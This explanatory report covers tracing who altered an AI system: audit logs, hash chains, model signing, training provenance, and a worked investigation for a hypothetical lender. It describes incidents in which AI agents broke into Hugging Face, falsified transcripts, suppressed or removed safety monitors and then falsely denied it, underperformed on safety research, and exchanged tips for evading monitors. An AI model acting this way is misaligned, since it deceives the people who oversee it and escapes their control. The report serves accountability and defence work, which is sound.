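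More records also mean more coincidences. Suppose that each of the 11 innocent suspects has a 5% chance of having done something odd that week, such as logging in at midnight. The chance that at least one of them looks suspicious is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. If investigators have already decided that someone is guilty, they may mistake that person's midnight login for proof.

Surveillance also tends to fall on junior staff, because senior managers decide whom to monitor. If the lender records the labelling team's every keystroke but not the meeting where executives chose the threshold, its logs will contain far more evidence against the clerks than against the executives.

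## Who made the change when an AI agent made it?

Suppose the lender's analyst asks an AI agent to tidy the loan file before retraining. The agent works under her login and passes part of the job to a second agent, a *subagent*. By the end, 400 loans from the troubled district have changed from "repaid" to "defaulted". A colleague approves the new file without reading all of it. The log records the changes under the analyst's account, just as it would if she had typed them herself.

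The third step of attribution is to find the account or process that made a change. When an AI agent works under a user's login, the log identifies the account but not the process. If the agent makes 2,000 edits a week and the user makes 50, an edit picked at random from the account has about a 2% chance of being hers. That figure doesn't apply directly to a suspicious edit, which isn't picked at random, but she can still plausibly deny making it. The fourth step is even harder because several parties contributed to the change.

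| Who contributed | What they did | What they might say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst | Wrote the request | She asked for a tidy file, not for new labels |
| The colleague | Approved the result | The agent's summary did not mention the labels |
| The agent's developer | Trained the model | The lender gave the agent unclear instructions and too much access |
| The model | Produced the edits | Whatever it generates when someone asks, which may be wrong |

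The analyst, the colleague and the developer may all be telling the truth, or the analyst may have asked for the false labels and be using the agent to hide it.

AI companies already face this question with most of their code. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. This self-reported figure measures who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do. Transformer says a malicious employee could turn a well-behaved model to sabotage, or a model could sabotage code by itself. An auditor might find the same line of code in either case.

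### How OpenAI traced a break-in to its own agents

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By 20 July, OpenAI had evidence that the attackers were probably its own agents.

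In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explained how it made the connection. It had been testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software, inside an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. On 19 July, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity there, which nothing yet linked to Hugging Face. Investigators then found that agents had been storing files in an account at an outside company, and that the files included login credentials for Hugging Face. When OpenAI got in touch, the two companies found that their evidence matched:

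- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own response.
- The name of an OpenAI server had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- So had the outside storage account.

The credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, since the agents had found other Hugging Face credentials on public web pages, where anyone could have copied them. The server name was stronger evidence because it pointed to a machine that OpenAI ran.

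OpenAI knew that agents were misbehaving on its own network before the break-in at Hugging Face, which took place between 11 and 13 July. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to agents that were using an internal software package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The server failed on 4 July, and responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage, blocked the route the agents had used and let cyber tests resume on 7 July.

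Account names did not reliably show who was acting. The agents used credentials that ordinary Hugging Face users had leaked, so some of the activity would have appeared under those people's accounts. Inside OpenAI, many agents shared one credential for the package server by design. Agents also created their own accounts, and on 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had set up.

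Other labels were misleading too. An unknown third party had set up one of the outside systems involved and labelled it "CyberGym". Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July to make clear that ExploitGym's maintainers had not taken part.

### Telling 1,200 agents apart

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. Two worked for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and the third for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on about 1.2 million entries on the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded an agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the text a model writes as it works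 out what to do.

The agents shared logins, so Wijk and colleagues could not tell them apart by account and instead matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. After trying this with 100 randomly chosen messages, they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

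Orders could be traced from one agent to another. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to that agent.

The third step therefore went unusually well, but the chain did not end with a person. OpenAI had instructed the agents to use one specified weakness in each target and warned them that other approaches would fail. The assignments to attack Hugging Face came from other agents. Still, people at OpenAI had chosen the tests, switched off safeguards and trained the models. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its exercises cannot be solved as intended, which pushed agents towards cheating. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating, such as when an agent gained access to a hidden answer and earned a high score by copying it.

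These decisions might support a negligence claim, but they do not show that anyone intended a break-in. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs produced such behaviour, which METR admits could take weeks or months. That question was outside Wijk and colleagues' remit, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained the research model.

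The agents' motives looked different depending on the evidence. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Fortune concluded that the AI had not known it was hacking. Hugging Face worked mainly from traces on its own systems, while Wijk and colleagues could read the chains of thought. There, agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task, then joined it anyway.

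OpenAI and the outside investigators also disagreed about what the agents were trying to do, although both teams had access to the agents' reasoning. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to the tests. Wijk and colleagues thought they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

### Could investigators trust the transcripts?

The agents' reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, so many looked for ways to falsify those transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" as the output of a command that should have printed "REAL". All the examples they found were small, obvious trials, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

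OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts unless OpenAI meant different logs from the ones it handed over. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing their own, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

Most transcripts were also missing short stretches of activity, often because an agent's working environment had restarted. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators reconstructed approximate ones. They believed they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This was enough to establish the course of the attack, but an agent accused of a particular act could have done it during a gap in its transcript.

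The transcripts were far too long for people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, even though other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The researchers saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

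Hugging Face had trouble finding a model to analyse the attack logs. Tom's Hardware reports that two Anthropic models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with publicly released weights. Investigators of a large agent incident may therefore need an AI system that can do the work, won't refuse it and is unrelated to the suspects.

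### Incidents that came to light late

Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days, which gave OpenAI something to compare with its own evidence. Two incidents involving OpenAI's systems in June 2026 became known only weeks later. One concerned the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page lists findings and commitments about "unauthorized model activity affecting Australian government websites".

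The other June incident concerned a research dashboard, and the record does not show whether one of the changes was ever reversed. This gap matters beyond the question of blame, because nobody can tell which decisions relied on a false figure without knowing how long it stayed on a dashboard.

Outsiders who find an agent's work on a public website have even less evidence to work with. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a largely dormant German programming wiki. The agents had used the wiki for about two months to exchange tips on cheating and hiding from human monitors.

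About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Such names are a reasonable lead, but anyone can register one, including someone who wants OpenAI to take the blame. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI's network records showed its systems sending the same edits at the same times.

### The agent that removed a monitor and denied it

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaving AI systems. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) adds that OpenAI detected each incident the day it happened.

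In the first case, on 3 October, a researcher told an agent not to post anything in Slack, the company's chat service. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the agent eventually applied this rule to the monitor's safety alerts too and had its subagent suppress them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received an alert. The agent then truthfully told the researcher that no messages had been sent, but did not mention that the alerts had been suppressed.

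The second incident, on 6 October, involved an outright false statement. A user asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model to copy a feature from some reference code. Another agent had warned it never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it changed that requirement to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, which had no monitor. The agents removed the monitor from the user's code and replaced the test for it with one that required it to be absent. Anyone who relied on the new test would have thought the monitor was supposed to be missing.

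Astra reported that the work was finished but did not mention the monitor. When the user asked about it directly, Astra answered, "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. OpenAI called the denial false.

A record of the code alone would show that the monitor disappeared during a job the user had requested. The user could truthfully deny asking for its removal, but might have had trouble proving it. OpenAI could read the agents' messages to each other, so it could find where "never" became "as appropriate". The new wording resembles the vague goals people give machines when they want an excuse, but here a model introduced the vagueness.

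The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still trying to determine whether the agents did this because they were overzealous in following instructions or because they had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. The company had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

OpenAI plans to restart the agents from the same point many times and see how they continue, a test that has no equivalent for human suspects. The lender could likewise restart its agent 100 times from just before it edited the labels. If the agent changed them in 40 of those runs, the analyst's account would be quite believable. If it never did, her account would be weaker, although an agent that makes the mistake in 3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of not making it in 100 runs.

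Such a test requires the same model, instructions and files, which investigators may not have. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model behind most of the July attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

### Meta and the engineer who took the advice

A company can also describe an agent's mistake as a person's. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Futurism reports that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

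NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* quotes Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, as saying that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". Clayton added that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had known better or made other checks. This is a fair account of the third step, because a person made the change that exposed the data. But it leaves out the agent's unapproved post and whoever at Meta had enabled it to post. The engineer was close to being what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

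Clayton also pointed out that a footer identified the answer as coming from a bot, and that the employee's reply showed they knew this. Labelling an agent's work makes it easier to trace, but here the label also became evidence against the person who relied on it. Headlines about a "rogue" agent have the opposite fault, since they can excuse both the engineer and the company.

### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

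An investigator might ask the agent what it did and why, but *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) warns against treating a model's written reasoning as a literal account of how it reached a decision, because the model produces that reasoning by statistical prediction too. The paper argues that organisations should treat AI systems as potential insider threats, much as they treat trusted staff, and notes that people may also invent explanations for their own decisions afterwards.

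A person who deletes a file may remember doing it after the log is gone, but a language model questioned later usually has only the text it is given. If that text omits the deletion, the model can produce a confident but false account without any attempt to deceive. Grok's story about a "rogue employee" at xAI was worthless as evidence for a similar reason.

A chain of thought written before an action is better evidence than an explanation given after it. The July agents wrote openly about cheating and showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, even as they falsified other parts of their transcripts. But an innocent-looking chain of thought does not prove that an agent is innocent. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra sometimes reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In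 most of those sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly.

OpenAI confirmed the pattern by comparing tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the instructions presented a task as safety research, and about 16% when they presented a matching task as work on making AI more capable. Marcus Williams, a researcher at OpenAI, said there was no evidence that the poor work was strategic, and suggested that the model might find such tasks suspicious but avoid refusing openly. A single session would probably have looked like an agent struggling with a hard problem.

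Later models do not appear to have made this easier. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work.

### Separating the agent from its user

The lender could give each agent its own login, linked to the person who started the job and valid only until the job ends. The log would then distinguish the analyst's edits from her agent's, as long as neither could use the other's login. OpenAI moved partway towards this in early July, when it stopped giving new research jobs the shared credential for its package server. Separate logins alone would not have been enough, because the agents went on to use strangers' credentials.

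A login also does not show what anyone asked the agent to do. For that, the lender would need a *delegation record*, which preserves the exact instructions and permissions at each handover. It might look like this:

1. The analyst tells the agent, "Tidy the district's file, but don't change any labels."
2. The agent tells the subagent, "Make the file consistent with last year's copy."
3. The subagent changes 400 labels to match last year's copy.

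Here, the ban on changing labels disappeared at the second step, which clears the analyst. If she herself had given the instruction to copy the labels from a particular spreadsheet, investigators would return to what she knew about it.

In October 2026, three US agencies, including NIST, published voluntary guidance on handling incidents with very advanced AI systems. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's controls. Applying that definition also requires knowing what the agent was instructed to do.

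The lender would also need an *action trace*, a record of each command the agent ran and what it returned. Some of the July agents considered or tried deleting logs inside their own working environments, but OpenAI kept the main record elsewhere. The false entries in the transcripts show that even a safely stored trace is unreliable if the agent can alter the part of the system that produces it. The US agencies recommend routing agents' necessary network access through a monitored gateway, which could provide a second record to check against the first.

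OpenAI has extended its monitoring since July and now covers all internal deployments in which models use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November. It was also working on a way to shut down jobs that lack the required monitoring, which would address the cases where an agent launched unmonitored software. An alert can stop an agent quickly, but investigators still need the underlying trace months later.

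Keeping all of this creates a lot to read. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that AI agents greatly increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". With 1,200 agents constantly giving each other work, even a complete delegation record would be hard to follow.

An analyst could also exploit a weakness she has noticed in the agent. If it sometimes overwrites labels when it tidies a file, she can keep asking it to tidy the file until it does so. Her delegation record will match an honest colleague's, so the attempts she discarded would be better evidence.

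## What records would tie a change to a person?

The analyst's discarded attempts can count as evidence only if the lender kept them. The lender cannot keep everything, so it has to decide in advance which records an investigator might need. A record that ties a change to a person has to identify the exact file, the time and the account. The lender must also be able to show that nobody rewrote the record afterwards.

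### What to record at each stage

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a developer should record about a training run. Banerjee and Aarne add records of approvals and of the model in use. The table below applies these lists to the lender and adds system prompts and individual decisions. Its hashes are file checksums.

| Stage | What to record | What an investigator could learn |
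|---|---|---|
| Data | A hash of each version, the source and date of each part, every filter or edit, and which model wrote any synthetic examples | Whether labels changed, and when |
| Code | The exact version of the training scripts and of every borrowed library | Whether someone edited the training program |
| Training | Settings, random seeds, order of batches, type of graphics card, start and end times | Whether the recorded run really produced the model |
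| Checkpoints | Saved copies of the model and their hashes | When a behaviour first appeared |
| Evaluation | The tests, the results and the hash of the tested model | Whether the lender tested the model it deployed |
| Approval | Who approved the change, what they saw and what they expected it to do | Who else knew |
| System prompt and rules | The full text the model received, the threshold, and each edit with its reason | Whether a decision changed without any change to the weights |
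| Deployment | The hash of the model on the server, checked regularly | Whether someone swapped the model |
| Each decision | The inputs as the model received them, the versions in use, the score, the threshold and the officer who signed | Which part of the pipeline caused a rejection |

Even the type of graphics card matters, because an honest training step may not replay exactly on a different one. The order of batches matters because attackers can use it to poison a model, according to *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* from the standards group C2PA. Investigators can also compare the approver's description of an update with the new file. If the approver wrote that the update "tidies the address fields" but 400 labels differ from the old file, the mismatch is easy to see.

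Checkpoints take up the most space. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a full record might include the weights before and after every training step, along with the gradients and the batch, but they expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training runs, reduces the storage needed by computing a single hash that covers all the checkpoints from one pass through the data, then keeping only the checkpoints a verifier chooses to check.

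If training the billion-weight model took 20 passes, this would cut the storage needed at any one time from 20,000 gigabytes for the full log to about 1,000. The developer should still keep a few checkpoints from every pass so that investigators can date a change in behaviour.

### Making a record hard to rewrite

Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, a set of blog posts about attacking a small image classifier, includes an example of repudiation, in which an attacker called Mallory replaces the model file with a backdoored one and then denies it. To show how to catch her, the blogger set a Linux server to record every use of the file and then copied the file. The log entry showed the time, the command and the account, which was "ubuntu".

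That is the default account on many servers that run Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, so on a shared server the entry could point to anyone who knew how to log in. The entry also showed that someone had opened the file, but not whether the contents had changed. Comparing hashes of the file from before and after would show that. The blogger also recommends sending log entries to another machine quickly, because an intruder may delete them.

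Hashes can protect the log too. In a *hash chain*, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ entry(i))

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with entry i, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of an earlier hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces hashes 64 characters long, but the invented ones below have four. In this log, someone later changes "account 4" to "account 7" in the first entry.

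| Entry | Hash before the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 2 March, 23:10: account 4 changes 400 labels | 7c1e | d250 |
| 2. 3 March, 09:30: account 9 approves the loan file | a84f | 19b7 |
| 3. 3 March, 14:00: account 2 starts training | 36d9 | e0c3 |

The second and third entries have the same text as before, but their hashes change because each depends on the one above it. If the forger edits the first entry and leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who recomputes them will get d250 where the log has 7c1e. If she replaces that hash too, the second entry's stored hash will no longer match the recomputed one.

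She can also recompute all three hashes, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The new chain will pass every internal check. To expose her, someone outside her control must have kept the old final hash, 36d9. That person is called a *witness*. The lender could send its latest hash every evening to its auditor and regulator, who would learn nothing about the loans from it.

An administrator could still rewrite the day's entries before the evening message went out, so the lender should send the hash more often if it worries about its administrators. The witnesses should also compare hashes. Otherwise the lender could keep two versions of the log and send different witnesses the hashes of different versions.

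*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) puts the chance of undetected manipulation at no more than N × 2^(−κ), where N is the number of entries and κ measures the strength of the hash function. For a million entries and a strength of 128 bits, that is about 1 in 3 × 10³². However, the bound holds only if someone preserves the log's hashes and exports them, so a forger would do better to target whoever keeps those hashes than to try to break the hash function.

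A long hash chain is slow to check, because verifying an old entry means recomputing every later hash. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, A to D, the lender hashes each one, then hashes A's and B's hashes together and C's and D's together. It then hashes those two results together to get a single *root*. To prove that C is in the log, the lender needs to supply only D's hash and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone who has C can then recompute the root and compare it with the one the witnesses hold.

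Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels of pairing covers 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, so 20 hashes are enough to prove that any one of them is in the log. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 640 bytes. With such a proof, the lender could show a rejected applicant that her file was in the log on a given day without revealing anyone else's.

Hashing each loan separately would also help when the lender has to delete old training files for privacy reasons, because a single checksum cannot show which labels changed. Separate hashes for 50,000 loans would take 1.6 megabytes, and comparing two versions would identify the 400 altered records. Investigators could recover an old label by hashing the record with "repaid" and with "defaulted" to see which matches the stored hash. A thief could do the same, so the lender should mix a secret random number into each hash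 and store those numbers elsewhere. Regulators may still treat the hashes as personal data.

Such detailed records appear uncommon. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) concludes that existing systems either document the data in detail but give no way to verify the record, or protect their logs but omit what happened to individual examples.

A chain of hashes does not show who wrote an entry, so each analyst could also sign her entries with her own secret key. An administrator without her key could delete an entry but could not write a new one in her name. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible and again when the developer publishes it, because an insider could alter the model in between. If the two signatures cover different hashes and nobody recorded a conversion,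 investigators know to search the period between the signings.

### What organisations do now

The most developed practice is signing finished models. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced a free tool for this in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The tool works with models of any format or size. It lists the model's files with a hash for each, and the publisher signs the list. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature.

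Since March 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the signature covers the weights, configuration files and other parts together. But the company signs just before publication, so the signature would also cover anything an insider had changed during training.

A thief who copies an ordinary signing key can use it to sign files in the owner's name. Sigstore, a service for signing software, reduces this risk by issuing certificates that soon expire. As *Sentry* (2025) describes, the publisher logs in with an existing account and signs the file, and a public log records the publisher's identity and the signature. The signature's security then depends on the security of that account.

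Google's Kaggle, a site where people share models and datasets, tried automatically signing each model with its uploader's identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Sigstore's log provides "a complete audit trail" of these signings. The log covers only signing, so it would not show who edited the training labels beforehand.

Sigstore runs a central log. In *Best practices for signature verifcation*, a message to a security mailing list, Josefsson (2026) does not see the centralization as a major problem, since the design includes outside monitors and witnesses.

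Organisations often sign only some of a model's files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and settings the signature doesn't cover. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would block the attack, but the paper reports that people rarely do this on open model-sharing sites. The Grok incidents suggest why signing the whole bundle matters, because someone can change what a chatbot says by editing its prompt without touching the signed weights.

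Converting a model to a smaller format also breaks the link to the original signature. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". CoSAI says whoever converts a model should also sign the result, so that a chain of signatures leads back to the original.

Most public models come with far less documentation than this. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that uploaders named the model theirs was built on in 29.6% of cases, and at least one training dataset in only 7.1%. These are the uploaders' own statements, and an uploader could leave out a dataset or name the wrong one. Signatures on the site also used to be hard to check. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) noted that users could sign their uploads, but Hugging Face did not publish the keys outsiders needed to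 verify the signatures.

Records of how a model was made are less common than signatures on the finished model. Software developers have a standard for such records, called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). At its first build level, a producer supplies a statement of how it built a program. At the second, a hosted build service signs the statement. The third requires a build service with stronger protection against tampering. Version 1.2 also grades how producers manage their source code and its history.

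Developers can write these statements in a format called in-toto, and researchers have begun to adapt it to training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that trains a model and then signs a list of the datasets, results and other files involved, with their hashes. Users cannot run their own code on the platform, because they could use it to falsify the list. That makes the prototype impractical for a company whose engineers write new training code every day, even though those engineers are the insiders who would most need monitoring.

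Tan and colleagues propose a gate that checks such records before a model goes live, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and saves the reasons. They have not yet tested it, and they acknowledge that checking files cannot rule out a backdoor.

Under C2PA's guidance, the signed record for a fine-tuned model lists the original model and the fine-tuning dataset as ingredients, each with its hash. Each checkpoint's record lists the previous checkpoint. An investigator could follow these links back from a faulty model to the file where the fault began.

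The guidance draws on *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021). The system described there assumes that every computer and software tool it runs on is secure, but an investigator looking for a malicious insider cannot assume this. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) says that current methods have no efficient way to bind a signed dataset to the model that a developer trained on it. Proofs of learning, attestation by secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs are meant to provide that link.

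Some AI companies sign parts of individual conversations. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of the four vendors it examined had a product that signs a model's activity. Anthropic, for example, signs Claude's reasoning blocks so that it can later confirm that Claude produced them. Only the vendor can check these signatures, so a regulator investigating the lender's chatbot would have to take the vendor's word for the result.

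Two-person approval is a much older safeguard and needs no cryptography. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for changing datasets and deploying models, with a separate check that the deployed model matches the approved one. SLSA's *Requirements*, an early draft of the standard, required two-person review and indefinite retention of source code history only at its highest level. The level below required producers to keep the history for 18 months.

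A second person who must approve changes is useful to an investigator mainly as a witness. Someone who wants to change the labels secretly must either deceive this colleague, who can later testify about what he was told, or recruit him, in which case he can confess. This works only if the colleague reads what he approves. Banerjee and Aarne also concede that many of their measures slow work down enough to discourage companies from using them.

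### Which developers track their training data?

In Forethought's rough research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher there, describes three levels of protection against secret loyalties in the most advanced models. At all three levels, the company developing the models audits them for hidden behaviour.

| Level | What the company does besides auditing | What investigators would have after an incident |
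|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way, and prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model or its prompt | The real data, and a model they know nobody swapped |
| Plan B | Prevents swapping only | The right model, but perhaps not the data that shaped it |
| Plan C | Neither | Possibly the wrong model |

Davidson suspects that leading AI companies are at Plan C. If he is right, an attacker would not need to poison any data. It would probably be easier to fine-tune a disloyal copy of the model and replace the real one with it, and the copy would never have been audited. He offers no evidence about any particular company, and outsiders can rarely check such controls.

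He thinks companies will more likely than not reach Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, because very capable AI systems could help them build the tracking. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, he expects Plan B instead. Relying on AI systems to build the records that would expose a disloyal AI system creates some tension, particularly since OpenAI's agents have already removed a monitor from a user's code.

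Tracking has to start early to be of much use. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends hashing each training dataset before training begins and recording the hash in a log that nobody can rewrite. A developer that later presented different data would have to explain why the hashes did not match, whereas at Plan C it could present any data it liked.

### What a perfect log would miss

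Even if nobody could alter the log, it would cover only what passed through the systems that feed it. If an engineer copied a doctored model onto the server from a memory stick, the deployment log might have no entry. The lender could catch this by comparing two independent records. If the server's hourly hash changed at 3 a.m. and nobody had approved a deployment, the log missed something. But the comparison wouldn't reveal that a manager had told her in person to do it.

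A signature shows that someone used a key, and the key's owner can say it was stolen. She may be telling the truth, since an intruder who has her laptop can sign whatever she could sign. Keeping the key on a separate device that she has to touch each time she signs makes remote theft harder, so that excuse becomes less believable. She could still say a colleague borrowed the device.

Any log, including a training log, can preserve a lie told before the log began, such as the clerk's false labels. Stokes and colleagues write that once the hashes authenticate the data, software and model, "the system's integrity is assured". With their method, a user can confirm that a file is the one its creator issued, but not that the creator's labels were true.

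CoSAI similarly claims too much when it says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature may help a producer show that someone else altered its model later. But if the model was already faulty when the producer signed it, the signature would help the victim prove that the model came from that producer.

Finally, the log records only what people did, but some entries can help investigators work out their intent. They might show, for example, that a manager looked up how a higher threshold would affect the district before she raised it. The lender would know this only if it logged searches of its data as well as changes to its settings.

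### The lender's investigation, in order

Suppose the lender kept most of these records, and in April a local newspaper reports that the lender is turning away applicants from the troubled district. The lender should first preserve the evidence by suspending every script that deletes old logs, copying the live model, prompt, threshold and data feeds, and giving the hashes of those copies to someone outside the company. If any administrator is a possible suspect, someone else should do the copying. The lender also has to stop harming applicants, which it can do by sending the district's applications to human reviewers instead of retraining or replacing the suspect model, since changing the model might destroy evidence.

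Next, the lender should find out when the behaviour changed. If 100 people from the district apply each week and 30% are usually rejected, chance will typically move the number of rejections by about five either way, so a week with 45 would stand out. To date the change more precisely, the lender can run the same 1,000 old applications through each saved version of the system. Suppose the extra rejections first appear in the version that went live on 9 March. A factory closure cannot explain the difference, because the applications are the same each time. If the replay showed no difference, the lender would look instead at the data feed and at who was applying.

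The lender can then list everything that changed in the relevant period. For the threshold or the prompt, that period is the days around 9 March. For the model, it is longer, because someone could have altered the labels at any time since the lender assembled the data for the previous model. The list should include changes that look harmless and any difference between the server's hashes and those of the approved versions. Here it contains the 400 labels from 2 March, two edits to the training code and a slightly higher threshold.

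Starting with the explanation that is quickest to test saves time. Restoring the old threshold takes minutes and lowers the district's rejection rate from 45% to 43%. Undoing the code edits and retraining makes no difference. Restoring the old labels and retraining several times, to allow for random variation, gives an average of 32%. Restoring both the labels and the threshold brings the rate back to 30%. The labels therefore account for about 13 of the 15 extra percentage points and the threshold for the other two. If the separate effects had not added up to the combined effect, the changes would have been interacting, and the lender could not have clearly divided the increase between them.

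The lender only now needs to know who was using account 4 at 23:10 on 2 March. It should check which computer connected, whether anyone approved the login on a phone, who was in the building and whether an AI agent was working under that account. It should check the same records for everyone who had access, since innocent people also log in late. Investigators should ask the account's owner what she did that evening before they show her the log, so they can test her answer against it.

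An outsider should carry out the last stage. The data team has an interest in blaming a faulty script, and the manager who set the target for defaults has an interest in blaming the data team. The investigator should work from the copies made at the start and choose which questions to ask, which OpenAI's visitors from METR and Redwood Research could do only in part. Before running any tests, the investigator should write down what each explanation predicts:

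- **A faulty merge of two tables** would probably have damaged other columns too. If it struck at random and the district had 5% of the loans, only about 20 of the 400 changed labels would be there.
- **Someone using the analyst's account** might have connected from an unfamiliar computer, or while she was demonstrably somewhere else.
- **An AI agent's mistake** should appear in the agent's own records, and might recur if the lender restarts the agent from the same point.
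- **An honest correction** requires a source for the new labels that existed before 2 March.

The analyst says she copied the corrections from another team's spreadsheet. The investigator finds the spreadsheet in a backup from 27 February, so she did not invent it afterwards. It lists 360 of the 400 loans, and the next question for her is where the other 40 came from.

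## Can cryptography or trusted hardware prove how a model was trained?

The investigator found the 40 unexplained loans because the lender let her read its files. An outside developer might refuse to share the training data and weights that a regulator needs to replay a training log, since the data could be confidential and a rival would pay for a copy of the weights. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to confirm that a model came from particular data and code without seeing the data or trusting the developer. Two approaches are *zero-knowledge proofs*, which rely on mathematics, and *attestation*, in which secure hardware signs a statement about which code ran on which inputs.

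### How a proof of training works

A zero-knowledge proof of training takes four steps:

1. The developer publishes *commitments* to its data and to the model's starting weights. A commitment is like a sealed envelope, because nobody else can read the contents and the developer cannot change them later.
2. The developer writes out each training step as a list of equations.
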